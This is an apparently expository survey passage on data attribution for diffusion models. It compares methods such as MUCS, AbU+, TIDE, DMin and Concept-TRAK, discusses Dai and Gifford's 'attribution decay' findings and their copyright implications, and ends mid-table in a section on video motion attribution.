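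MUCS also scores the training images differently. For each noise draw, it divides the change in loss by the sum of the losses before and after, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.33, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as only 0.09. It averages the result over 100 draws, using the same noise for both models and for every training image. Shared noise mattered most. When Serrà and colleagues used separate noise, the accuracy score on MS-COCO fell by 19%, and when they used plain differences in loss, it fell by 6%.

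Influence functions are derived for small changes to a model, so the derivation no longer justifies the scores when the model has become almost as bad at the query as an untrained network. The evidence for MUCS comes from the seed-consistency tests, where it was among the most accurate methods. It is faster than AbU but still takes 23 minutes per query on CIFAR-10 and 57 on MS-COCO, using an H100 graphics processor.

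The two groups disagree about how well AbU works. In Wang and colleagues' retraining tests, it found influential images about as well as D-TRAK or better when judged by the loss. In Serrà and colleagues' tests, it scored between 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than the score for removing random images. Their version also returned many of the same images for different queries. On average, two of its lists shared 26% to 40% of their images, compared with 3% to 4% for MUCS.

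One possible reason is that Serrà and colleagues tuned their version of AbU on a CIFAR-10 model that takes no prompt, whereas the original was designed around the weights that process the prompt. Whatever the reason, AbU's accuracy on one model is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

### Teaching a fast search to imitate a slow method

Image generators usually charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they can't afford hours of computing to attribute each one. Their solution is distillation: they use AbU+ to label a large number of examples, then train a much faster method to predict its rankings. For MS-COCO it works like this:

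1. Generate 5,000 pictures.
2. For each picture, find the 10,000 training images that look most similar according to DINO, and rank them with AbU+.
3. Train a small network that turns the DINO features of an image and the CLIP features of its caption into a vector of 768 numbers. The cosine similarity between the vectors of a generated picture and a training image should predict that image's rank.
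4. Compute the vectors of all the training images and store them.

Attributing a new picture then means computing its vector and finding the nearest stored vectors. During training, one example in ten is a random image from outside the 10,000, assigned the worst possible rank. Without these examples, the network gets worse at recognising images unrelated to the query.

To measure how much accuracy this loses, Wang and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked images for 110 generated pictures and retrained the model separately for each picture. These are the average results after removing 1,000 images:

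| Method | Time per query | Storage | Rise in loss (thousandths) | Change in pixels (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | – | – | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| DINO and CLIP text features, untrained | 19 ms | 578 MB | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Distilled AbU+ | 19 ms | 354 MB | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| D-TRAK | 47 s | 30 GB | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| AbU+ | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 7.1 | 6.2 |

The distilled method is about 2,500 times faster than D-TRAK and 440,000 times faster than AbU+. It adds almost nothing to the 21.5 seconds needed to generate an image.

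Removing the images selected by the distilled method raised the loss 81% as much as removing those selected by AbU+, after subtracting the effect of removing random images. But the same features already reached 57% before distillation. Measured by the change in pixels, both versions reached 58%, so distillation brought no improvement for lists of this length, though it helped somewhat when 4,000 images were removed.

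The method requires a lot of one-off computation, mostly to label the examples. For MS-COCO, labelling took 1,250 GPU-hours and training the small network took one. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, labelling took 15,150 GPU-hours and training took six. Running AbU+ on a single Stable Diffusion query took 15 hours, so the small network starts to save computation overall after about 1,000 queries.

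The 15 hours covered only the 100,000 LAION images most similar to the query according to CLIP. Searching all 400 million for a single query would take about 60,000 GPU-hours, or almost seven years on one GPU. The distilled method could search them all, since their vectors would take up about 1.2 terabytes, but Wang and colleagues tested its rankings only within the 100,000 candidates.

Distillation also discards the strength of each image's influence. The small network learns only how the training images rank by influence, so its output doesn't show whether the influence is concentrated in a few images or spread over thousands.

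### Reading the model's own activations

TIDE is the distilled version of TID, the gradient method of Liu and colleagues. It takes its input from inside the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues' network takes only the finished picture and its caption, so it would give two generators the same attribution if they produced the same picture from the same prompt. TIDE adds noise to the picture, runs the diffusion model once, sums the activations from all 12 of its transformer blocks, and turns the sum into 768 numbers. The added network has 3.2 million parameters, about 3% as many as the diffusion model.

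TID can also label examples more efficiently than AbU+. It scores every pair of images in a batch using one forward and backward pass per image, so a batch of 128 yields more than 8,000 labelled pairs. Liu and colleagues compute these labels during training without storing them.

The training objective gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Each pair of images is weighted by the difference between their values of $1/\log_2(1+r)$, where $r$ is an image's rank under TID. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 therefore gets over a thousand times the weight of swapping ranks 100 and 101.

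TIDE answers a query in milliseconds. It learns from pairs of real training images but has to attribute generated ones. The switch seems to do little harm, since its rankings for generated images correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89. In the seed-consistency tests, it lost at most about 0.04 of TID's score.

These results used 32 noise draws per image, each with its own vector. At 32 bits per number, the vectors would take up about 12 gigabytes for MS-COCO and 39 terabytes for 400 million images, which would also require almost 13 billion passes through the model. Using one draw would divide both the storage and the number of passes by 32, and Liu and colleagues found that the number of draws affected accuracy less than the random seed did. But they tested TIDE only on the small models and images used in the retraining tests. Each model and dataset also needs its own version of TIDE.

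### Size, speed and access

The systems have been demonstrated at very different scales:

| System | Largest model tested | Training images ranked | Time per query | Needed for each new query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMin | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 9,288 | Under 1 s, plus the query's gradients | Model weights, compressed gradients |
| AbU+ | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100,000 of 400 million | 15 h | Model weights, training images |
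| MUCS | 146 million parameters | 118,287 | 57 min | Model weights, training images |
| Distilled AbU+ | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100,000 of 400 million | 19 ms on MS-COCO | Stored vectors |
| TIDE | About 100 million parameters | 118,287 | Milliseconds | Model weights, stored vectors |

DMin and AbU+ work with large models, TIDE can answer many queries, and distilled AbU+ does both. None of them has ranked every image in a training set of hundreds of millions.

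Published times also depend on which steps researchers count. For D-TRAK on MS-COCO, Wang and colleagues report 47 seconds per query, while Serrà and colleagues report 101 minutes. The figures probably differ because only the second includes the time to compute the training images' gradients, which can be done in advance.

All five systems need both the model's weights and its training images at some point. MUCS also reuses the original noise schedule, loss and optimiser. The distilled version of AbU+ needs the weights and images only during preparation, and can then attribute pictures without them. Outside researchers could do this work on Stable Diffusion because its weights and the LAION data were public. If a model's owner keeps the weights and training data private, only the owner can run these methods, and nobody else can check the results.

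### Checking a ranking without retraining

Wang and colleagues' MS-COCO test required 330 retrained models for each attribution method, one for each of the 110 pictures at each of three list lengths. They did not attempt this for Stable Diffusion, because even a few retraining runs would cost too much. Researchers instead rely on weaker evidence.

For Stable Diffusion, Wang and colleagues checked whether the distilled method agreed with AbU+. This check can't reveal AbU+'s own mistakes or influential images outside the 100,000 candidates. On MS-COCO, limiting AbU+ to the 10,000 most similar images didn't change how much the loss rose when they removed the top 500 or 1,000, but the loss rose less when they removed 4,000. Those 10,000 images were 8% of the training set, whereas the 100,000 candidates from LAION were 0.025%.

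Lin, Lao and Zhao generated pictures from prompts in the same style as one of their six collections, presumed that collection to be the source, and counted how many of the top-ranked training images came from it. For the full Stable Diffusion 3 model, 96% of the top five images for flower pictures came from the flower collection. For pictures of Lego sets, 63% came from the Lego collection, which made up only 0.4% of the training images. This shows that the gradients contain information about a picture's subject, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked flower images affected the output more than the other flower images did.

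Two of the results are also odd. CLIP similarity found no flowers among its top 100 images, which is worse than chance and suggests an error in the comparison. Searching the index sometimes gave better results than comparing the query with every training image (63% versus 58% for Lego sets), although the index is only supposed to approximate the full comparison.

The DMin paper includes a retraining test on a small model of handwritten digits. The test removed the 14,562 training images that DMin ranked highest for the 500 generated digits with the thickest strokes, then retrained the model on the remaining 45,438. The retrained model generated digits with thinner strokes. But the paper reports no comparison with removing the training digits with the thickest strokes, which might have had the same effect.

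The remaining option is to test a method on small models and assume the results carry over to large ones, but they may not. Serrà and colleagues found that combining MUCS with three simple similarity measures raised its score on MS-COCO from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.71. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, image features were the most useful for predicting AbU+'s rankings on MS-COCO, while text features were essential on Stable Diffusion.

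For one Stable Diffusion prompt that mentioned a lunar sage and magical owls, both AbU+ and its distilled version ranked training images of owls highest, although the generated picture contained no owls. Those images may have shaped how the model interpreted the prompt, or the ranking may reflect the prompt's words instead of the picture. The second explanation would not be surprising, because the method changes only the weights that process the prompt. Retraining Stable Diffusion without the owl images could show which explanation is right.

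## Does any single image or artist matter once the training set is large?

An attribution method ranks the training images for every generated picture, so some image always comes first, even if removing it would make no difference. To measure the effect of single removals, Dai and Gifford took each image, person or artist out of a training set, one at a time, and generated the same picture again. The largest change that any single removal could cause shrank as the training set grew, a finding they call attribution decay. In their larger models, the picture often stayed almost the same whichever one they removed.

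Influence functions estimate the effects of these removals. If the true effects are close to zero, even perfect estimates would only rank tiny effects.

### Removing data by switching off parts of a model

Retraining takes one run per unit. Dai and Gifford avoid this with a diffusion ensemble, a group of diffusion models (components) that train separately on different parts of the data. At each step of generation, every component predicts the noise, and the ensemble uses the average:

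$$\epsilon_{\text{ens}}(x_t, t) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \epsilon_{\theta_k}(x_t, t)$$

Here $K$ is the set of components that are switched on, $|K|$ is its size, and $\theta_k$ are the parameters of component $k$. To remove a unit, one switches off every component that was trained on it and generates the picture again from the same prompt and noise. Dai and Gifford call this ablation. The remaining components were not trained on the unit, so it did not affect their parameters.

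The difficulty is to remove one unit without losing others along with it. Each unit therefore gets its own code, a string of 0s and 1s that determines which components train on it. With four components and six artists, the codes could look like this:

| Artist | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
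| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing artist A means switching off components 1 and 2. Component 3 was trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so the remaining components still cover all the other artists.

This works for any artist because every code is unique and contains the same number of 1s. Each artist has two components, so switching off A's components would remove B only if B had the same two. That is impossible because A and B would then share a code.

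If half of $n$ components train on each unit, there are $\binom{n}{n/2}$ codes, so the number grows from 6 with four components to 705,432 with 22. Most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford's 2024 preprint, had 22 components. Training 22 models on half of the data each takes about 11 times as much computation as training one model on all of it, if every model makes the same number of passes through its data. Retraining once for each of 50,000 images, with that image left out, would take about 50,000 times as much. Generating a full set of 50,000 alternative pictures still took up to a few days.

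Ablation removes the chosen unit completely, but it has side effects that retraining would not. Only half of the original components were trained on F's work, but both of those left after removing A were, so F gains influence. The average also covers fewer components. These side effects probably make the pictures change more, so they are unlikely to explain why Dai and Gifford found such small changes.

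The removal is less complete for artworks. In the preprint, the ensembles for art worked on compressed codes from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which turns images into codes and back. Dai and Gifford note that this autoencoder's training data may overlap with theirs, and switching off components of the ensemble doesn't change the autoencoder. For some of the face models, they trained a separate autoencoder on other images to rule out overlap.

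### The counterfactual radius

Each removal produces an alternative version of the generated picture. The counterfactual radius (CR) is the distance between the original and the alternative that differs from it most:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y) = \max_i\; d(y,\, y'_i)$$

where $y$ is the original picture, $y'_i$ is the version generated without unit $i$, and $d$ is a measure of how much two images differ. If removing each of three artists moves a picture by 0.2, 0.1 and 1.5, its radius is 1.5. One influential unit is enough to make the radius large. A small radius means that the picture didn't need any single unit.

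Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, small photographs, faces and artworks. They generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and averaged the radii. They measured differences between images both pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that compares content. With either measure, the average radius roughly followed an inverse power law:

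$$\overline{\mathrm{CR}} \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If $b$ were 0.25, for example, halving the radius would take 16 times as many images.

The size of the training set accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles in pixel distance ($R^2 = 0.85$), but only 59% in semantic distance. Some scatter is expected because the ensembles were trained on very different kinds of image. Still, the evidence is firmer for pixels than for content. In the preprint's similar fit to 23 ensembles, the decline was not statistically significant for two measures based on DINOv2, but the 2026 paper reports a significant decline with DINOv2.

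Dai and Gifford also looked at more typical removals, using the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the changes instead of the largest change. These fell too, but the lower percentiles fell less. This makes sense if most training images make little difference even in a small set. As the set grows, it is mainly the few images that did matter that lose their influence.

### People and artists

The unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. For all three kinds of unit, the radii were significantly smaller with the largest training set than with the smallest.

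The 2026 paper's result for artists depends on only two models, the ones behind the Campin and Jones examples. The smaller one was trained on 1,336 images of faces from artworks by 744 artists, and the larger one on 50,000 artworks of many kinds, by 2,108 artists according to the preprint. The smaller model's pictures were also noticeably blurrier, so some of the drop could come from the change in subject or image quality rather than the size of the training set. For the preprint, Dai and Gifford also trained an ensemble on 6,414 landscapes by 946 artists, from the same collection as the larger set, but the 2026 comparison doesn't include it.

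The average artist contributed about two works to the smaller set, or 0.13% of it, and 24 works to the larger one, or 0.05%. Because that share fell, we can learn little from the comparison about an artist whose share stays the same as the training set grows.

### Could something else explain the decay?

Dai and Gifford repeated the experiment under several other conditions:

| Condition | Images in smallest set | Images in largest set |
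|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, retrained without each image | 256 | 1,024 |
| Ensembles that follow text prompts | 712 | 162,770 |
| Ensembles that follow class labels | 256 | 8,192 |
| Same number of passes through the data | 10,627 | 162,770 |
| Same share of the data removed each time | 256 | 8,192 |

The radius was significantly smaller with the largest set in every case, by both measures. The retraining test, which required 1,282 models, is the most important check on the method because it doesn't use an ensemble. It confirms that the decay isn't an artefact of ablation, though only for very small training sets.

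One obvious explanation for the decay is that a single image makes up 0.4% of a set of 256 but only 0.01% of a set of 8,192. For the last condition in the table, Dai and Gifford kept the share constant by dividing the digits at random into 96 groups and removing one group at a time. Removing about 85 digits out of 8,192 still changed the pictures less than removing about three out of 256.

However, there is a simple reason to expect this result when the groups are random. Take the one-parameter model from earlier, which learns the mean of its training numbers. Removing a fraction $f$ of the numbers moves the mean by

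$$\frac{f}{1-f}\,\big(\bar{x} - \bar{x}_{\text{removed}}\big)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the numbers and $\bar{x}_{\text{removed}}$ is the mean of the removed ones. Larger random groups have means closer to the overall mean. When the groups become 32 times as large, as they did here, the typical difference shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7, even though $f$ stays the same.

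An artist's works are not a random sample of art. Removing the largest tenth of a set of numbers moves the mean by about the same amount however many numbers there are. The preprint includes a similar experiment that removed whole classes, such as all the sevens or all the shirts. Removing a class, whether by ablation or by retraining, generally made the models generate fewer images of it. The one exception was pullovers, which seemed to become more common after retraining, probably because the classifier that counted them confused them with similar clothes.

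The control therefore shows that a shrinking share of the training set isn't the only cause of the decay, but a distinctive body of work might still matter if it kept its share as the set grew.

### Pictures that no removal changes

A radius of zero means that every alternative is identical to the original. This practically never happens when pixel values can vary continuously, so Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 had a radius of zero. They call these fully unattributable.

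This proves that such pictures exist, but they made up only 0.4% of the total, and the test made them easier to find. According to the preprint, the ensemble had 20 components, each trained on only about a tenth of the data. Removing one of the 190 groups of digits therefore switched off only about two components, whereas most of the other ensembles lost half of theirs. But each group contained about 316 digits, so the 14 pictures survived removals much larger than a single image.

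### Similar images whose removal changes nothing

Decay also makes resemblance less reliable as evidence. Dai and Gifford attributed each generated picture to the most similar training image, removed that image's unit from the model, and generated the picture again. They then checked whether the new picture was still closest to the removed image. If it was, the resemblance didn't depend on that image, since the new model had never seen it.

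The attribution can also change for reasons unrelated to the removed unit, so they compared the result with removing a random one. The false attribution rate is

$$\mathrm{FAR} = \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is how often the attribution stays the same after they remove the attributed unit, and $p_2$ is how often it stays the same after they remove a random one. If the two figures were 60% and 80%, the rate would be 75%.

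The rate of false attributions tended to rise with the size of the training set. To rule out differences between collections as the cause, Dai and Gifford trained two further series of 62 ensembles, one on digits and one on clothing, and the rate rose almost without interruption in both. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, the image-licensing specialist Paul Melcher describes the rate as approaching 1 and concludes that the nearest match is almost never the real cause. This slightly overstates the result, because an attribution counts as false here if the model could have produced the picture without that image, which may still have been one of many that contributed.

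In the preprint, Dai and Gifford also tried a faster method that uses a straight line to estimate the effect of switching off components (ablation), much as influence functions estimate the effect of removing data. It generally predicted the effects of ablation well. But in the experiment with 384 training images, its eight top-ranked images included at least one of the eight most similar ones for 838 of 1,024 pictures, compared with 272 for actual ablation and 283 for retraining. A linear estimate can therefore rank lookalikes highly far more often than real removal does, so a list of plausible-looking images is not evidence that the estimate is right.

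### Models with no training images in common

Earlier work had found that the particular images in a large training set matter surprisingly little. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained two models on subsets of a collection of celebrity faces, with no images in common, and started both models from the same noise.

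With up to 100 training images each, the two models reproduced images from their own training sets, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 each, the generated faces still resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000 each, the two models generated nearly identical faces, which no longer looked like any image in either training set.

Replacing all the training data is a far larger change than leaving out one image, yet it had almost no effect on the picture. This also helps explain Dai and Gifford's results. The components of an ensemble train on different halves of the data, and if large halves lead to nearly the same model, the choice of which components to switch off hardly matters.

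Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute part of this agreement to the network itself. They found that, when removing noise, the network keeps patterns that follow an image's outlines and smooth areas and weakens the rest. It used such patterns even on artificial images where other patterns would have worked better. Some features of a generated picture may therefore come from the network's design rather than from any training image.

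Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same stability in the probabilities that models assign to images. They trained models on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 and computed the log-probability of generated images. Once the subsets were large enough, a given image had almost the same log-probability under each model, whichever half of the data they had removed. It was extremely rare for two models to rank a pair of images in opposite orders of probability. The denoising loss and the ELBO also became nearly identical between models, and the ELBO did so with smaller subsets.

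The LDS compares only rankings, so with a large training set, a method could score well by correctly ordering differences that are too small to matter.

Both experiments compared subsets of a single collection. Models trained on different halves of a set of celebrity faces produce similar images because either half is enough to learn what such faces look like. A model trained on bedrooms would have generated bedrooms instead, so individual images can be interchangeable in a large training set while its overall content still determines what the model produces.

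### When every copy is dispensable

Under Dai and Gifford's definition, a picture is attributable to a unit if, all else being equal, the model would have generated a different picture without that unit. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 account of causation also depends on what would have happened without the cause. Such accounts have a well-known difficulty with effects that have two causes, either of which would have been enough on its own.

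The two copies of a painting from earlier are an example. Removing either copy changes nothing because the other remains, so neither adds to the counterfactual radius. The generated picture can therefore count as unattributable even if removing both copies would change it completely.

The same applies to a set of 50,000 artworks. Finding that removing any one artist's work barely changes the model's outputs doesn't show that the artists' work as a whole has no influence on them.

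Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai whether the result clears AI companies of copyright infringement. Dai answered that if every artwork were removed, "then obviously the model wouldn't exist". The preprint lists as a limitation that its analysis does not consider removing several sources together.

Dai and Gifford also explain the decay by redundancy. They conjecture that the features a model relies on are spread over many training images, so if one image is missing, the others can make up for it. If so, removing duplicates from the training data might make pictures easier to attribute. They didn't test this, but two experiments suggest that removing exact copies would not be enough. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had already removed duplicates from their face images, as had Dai and Gifford from the black-and-white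 digits, so the redundancy must have come from different images that shared features.

Press reports often missed the distinction between removing one unit and removing all the units that could replace it. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggested that a generated image might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work was removed. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) reported that outputs are completely unattributable, even if they look exactly like an artist's work, although the paper's title says only that they "often" are.

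Melcher objects that a model can't render a specific painting it has no information about, so if the result is recognisable, the information must have come from the training data. He argues that ablating a file leaves reproductions, crops and descriptions of the work in the data. Dai made a similar point when Yavuz asked about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. He said a model trained without any of Hockney's works might still generate something like it if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data. In both cases, the files removed are only part of the source that someone means to remove. Removing "everything by Picasso" would have to include photographs of his paintings, posters and imitations.

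Melcher then concludes, without support from the evidence, that a trained model contains no information about which images produced which output, so no tool could find any. Dai and Gifford claim more narrowly that better methods will probably not make it possible to attribute pictures to individual images, people or artists. They say that their findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups of images.

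### Why can removing 2% still change a picture?

Attribution decay need not conflict with the retraining tests, in which removing a method's top-ranked images changed the results. Those tests remove large groups of images, and the effect depends on which images are removed as well as how many.

Suppose 50 of 50,000 training images show windmills, and a model needs at least ten of those images to learn to draw a windmill. Removing one leaves 49, so each image's leave-one-out influence is zero. Removing a random 2% of the data takes out 1,000 images, but on average only one of them shows a windmill. If an attribution method ranks all 50 windmill images in its top 2%, removing that 2% leaves the model unable to draw windmills, so the method has found images that matter as a group even though removing any one of them has no effect.

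A real model doesn't have such a sharp threshold, but this fits what happened in practice. Removing a random 40% of the data left pictures very similar, while smaller removals based on attribution scores changed them more. Serrà and colleagues chose to combine the top 2% for each of 20 pictures because this gave scores clearly above chance while removing less than half of the data. The seed-consistency test is therefore evidence that methods can find influential groups of images, but each image could still be dispensable on its own.

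With a large training set, the first image in an influence ranking may be no more necessary than the hundredth, and the useful result may be what the first thousand have in common. Influence functions can help find such a group because they add up many small effects that point in the same direction. But the estimate is linear, so it can't show how many of the group's images would have to be removed before the output visibly changed.

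### From 160,000 images to a billion

Dai and Gifford write that attribution is practically impossible for today's diffusion models, because companies train some of them on about a billion images. Their largest set was about 6,000 times smaller. The sets they studied differ in size by a factor of only 636, so extending their results to a billion images means extrapolating over a wider range than the data cover. In the preprint, they extended the trend to 100 million images and predicted a radius of about 7 in pixel distance, which they describe as imperceptible. Spread evenly over a 256 by 256 pixel image, that distance would change each colour value by about 0.016, or four steps out of 255 if the values run from 0 to 1.

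The trend may not continue that far, because commercial models also have far more parameters. Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that memorisation occurs when the training set is small relative to the network's capacity. Increasing both might have a different effect from increasing only the number of images.

The number of relevant images could also matter more than the total. A billion images may include only a few dozen by a little-known illustrator, and a prompt that names the illustrator could make the model rely on them. Dai and Gifford tested text prompts only on models of celebrity faces. If their conjecture about redundancy is right, pictures of rare subjects should be easier to attribute than the size of the training set suggests.

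Their results also come from ensembles, an unusual kind of model that averages the predictions of many components. Averaging may dilute what any one component has learned from a particular image, which could make an ensemble's pictures less attributable than an ordinary model's. The ensembles' pictures were comparable in quality to those of ordinary models trained on the same data, with scores on a standard measure rarely differing by much more than a factor of two. But the comparison with retrained models covered at most 1,024 digits, so it can't show whether the two kinds of model have similar radii at larger sizes.

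Finally, the power law describes averages, and individual pictures can be exceptions. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that even models trained on about a billion images generate near-identical copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million, or about 100 in every 100 million pictures. As a safeguard for models built as ensembles, they suggest computing each picture's radius and generating a new picture whenever the radius is too large.

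This would catch a near-copy of an image that appears only once in the training data. It could miss a near-copy of an image that appears ten times, because removing any one of the ten would leave the other nine. The radius would then be small even though the source would be obvious to anyone who looked. Detecting the copying would require treating all ten as a unit, which means finding them first. A simple similarity search may do that better than any estimate of influence.

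## What have attributions shown about how these models behave?

Attribution can reveal something about a model even when no single training image matters. If the top-ranked examples have something in common, they may show what kind of data the model relies on for a particular object, style or movement. Researchers have used rankings this way to study how image models combine concepts, how video models learn movement and what music models take from recordings. Some tested their findings by retraining a model, while others only checked whether the top-ranked examples made sense.

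### Red triangles from a model that never saw one

A ranking for a whole picture mixes up everything in it. For a pencil drawing of the cartoon character Pikachu, TRAK tends to return other pencil drawings, although the character's owner would want to know where Pikachu came from. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, therefore attribute one concept at a time. (This is Yonghyun Park, not the Sung Min Park who led the work on TRAK.)

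Their method gives the network the same noisy picture twice, once with the full prompt $c$, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu", and once with a prompt $c_-$ that leaves out the concept, such as "pencil drawing". The difference between the two noise predictions is what the word "Pikachu" adds. Up to a constant factor, the gradient for the query is then

$$\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t; c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t; c_-)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla\epsilon_\theta(x_t; c)$$

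This has the same form as the gradients of the denoising loss and D-TRAK's substitute, but it weights the derivatives of the network's output by the difference the concept makes.

Concept-TRAK also changes the gradient for a training image, making it depend on how the noisy picture would have to change for its denoised version to look more like that training image. It scales the gradients at all noise levels to the same length, then combines them with an inverse curvature matrix, as TRAK does.

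To test the method, Park and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 pictures of triangles and circles in red or blue, but left out all the red triangles. The model still learned to draw red triangles on request. They then looked at the ten training pictures that each method ranked highest for a generated red triangle:

| Method | Triangles in the top ten | Red shapes in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
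| Concept-TRAK (one list for shape, one for colour) | 80% | 90% |
| DAS | 100% | 0% |
| D-TRAK | 100% | 0% |
| TRAK | 60% | 30% |

Concept-TRAK separated the two sources. Its list for shape was mostly blue triangles and its list for colour was mostly red circles, while DAS and D-TRAK returned only blue triangles.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, though. No training picture is both red and a triangle, so the two percentages for a single list can't add up to more than 100%. Concept-TRAK gets two lists, each for a concept the user specifies. When Park and colleagues averaged D-TRAK's gradients over 256 pictures that shared one attribute and varied in the other, D-TRAK scored 100% for both shape and colour. The older gradients evidently contain information about separate concepts, and Concept-TRAK's advantage is that it can extract this information from a single picture.

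When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller pictures and a different network, D-TRAK almost always found the right colour but almost never the right shape, the reverse of the earlier result. The attribute that dominates a whole-image ranking can therefore depend on details of the set-up unrelated to what the picture shows.

Neither group retrained this model without the top-ranked pictures. They only checked whether those pictures had the right attribute, and a search for pictures labelled "red" would pass that test without using the model. We also know in advance that the model learned red from the red circles, because the training set contained no other red shapes. So the experiment is a useful test of the method but doesn't reveal much about the model.

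Park and colleagues argue that the LDS is unsuitable for concepts because a random half of the training data usually still contains plenty of examples of a common concept. This is a good objection to removing pictures at random, but it doesn't apply to removing the top-ranked ones, which should have been feasible for a model this small.

### Rare animals, familiar objects and parts of pictures

Nobody knows which training images Stable Diffusion learned a given concept from. Park and colleagues therefore adapted the benchmark from *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, which creates known sources by fine-tuning on exemplars. They instead froze the model and trained only a new word to stand for each exemplar. In a test on 48 generated pictures, with 100,000 other images in the pool, Concept-TRAK recovered the exemplars in its top ten 95.5% of the time, compared with 4% for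 TRAK.

The largest part of that improvement, from 56% to 95.5%, came from scaling the gradients to the same length, which has nothing to do with concepts. A bigger problem is that the model was frozen, so the exemplars affected the new word but never the network's weights. The result therefore shows that the method can match a word to the images it was learned from, but not that it can find images that influenced the network's weights.

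Park and colleagues generated pictures of five kinds of cat and ranked 100,000 LAION images by their estimated influence on each picture. A separate vision-language model judged that 93% of the top-ten images for domestic cats showed the right animal, compared with 66% for tigers and 19% for jaguars. The lists for jaguars sometimes contained tigers, and Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about jaguars partly from more common animals that look like them.

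If this interpretation is right, a model could learn to depict a rare subject from images of something else. But the evidence so far consists of plausible examples, and the 100,000 images may have included too few jaguars to fill the top ten. Retraining the model without tigers and checking whether its jaguars got worse would help decide between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 12,500 paintings in five styles and generated cats and dogs in each style. When they used their method to trace the style of an image, 89% of the ten highest-ranked paintings had the right style, but when they traced the animal, only 15% showed the right one. The other methods found the right animal at most 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion had already learned what cats and dogs look like, so it learned little about them from the paintings. Its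 original training images were not among the candidates, so no method could have ranked them.

One can also attribute part of a picture by position rather than by concept. *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector that marks which regions of training images influenced a generated picture. This could help with scenes whose parts come from many images. The patch comparisons in *Nonparametric Data Attribution* are also local, but they don't use the model.

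The evidence for the detector comes from individual examples and from a large synthetic dataset, built by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the correct regions are known. It does not come from removing regions and retraining. In one example from the supplement, the researchers trained a model on pictures of a toy seen only from above. The model then placed the toy unnaturally in new pictures, and they used the detector to find the toy and repair only that region. This shows that the detector can locate an object whose source is known, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary pictures, where the influence may not come from any one region.

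### Which clips teach a video model to move?

The best-tested findings concern video. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOTIVE, a method for finding clips that help a model generate realistic movement. Bettencourt and colleagues later used MOTIVE in their study of noise draws.

Ordinary gradients are poorly suited to tracing motion in generated video. The denoising loss averages over every part of every frame, and much of a typical frame hardly moves. Two clips with similar backgrounds or objects can therefore have similar gradients even if their motion is completely different. Clip length also distorts the ranking. Among clips of different lengths, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.78.

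Wu and colleagues reduced the effect of length by converting every clip to 81 frames. To isolate movement, they ran a program that tracks each pixel from frame to frame, and turned the speed of movement at each point into a weight between 0 and 1. Apart from a factor that depends only on the number of frames, the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\text{motion}} = \underset{f,\,p}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[\,w_{f,p}\; e_{f,p}^2\,\big]$$

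where $e_{f,p}$ is the prediction error at position $p$ in frame $f$, and $w_{f,p}$ is the weight. Suppose a ball rolls past a wall that fills 95% of the frame, and the errors are the same size everywhere. The wall then accounts for 95% of the ordinary loss. With a weight of 0 for the wall and 1 for the ball, the whole loss comes from the ball.

MOTIVE compares gradient directions at a single noise level, using the same noise for every clip. Like DMin, it doesn't use a Hessian.

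As queries, Wu and colleagues used 50 videos of ten kinds of movement, such as bouncing, rolling and floating. They ranked 10,000 clips for each query, selected the 10% that most often came near the top, and fine-tuned three video generators on them. The table gives the "dynamic degree", a benchmark score for how much movement the generated videos contain:

| Clips used for fine-tuning | Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | Wan2.2 (5 billion) | LTX (2 billion) |
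|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 42.0 | 36.5 |
| All clips | 42.0 | 45.3 | 38.9 |
| Random 10% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 37.8 |
| Top 10% without the motion mask | 43.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
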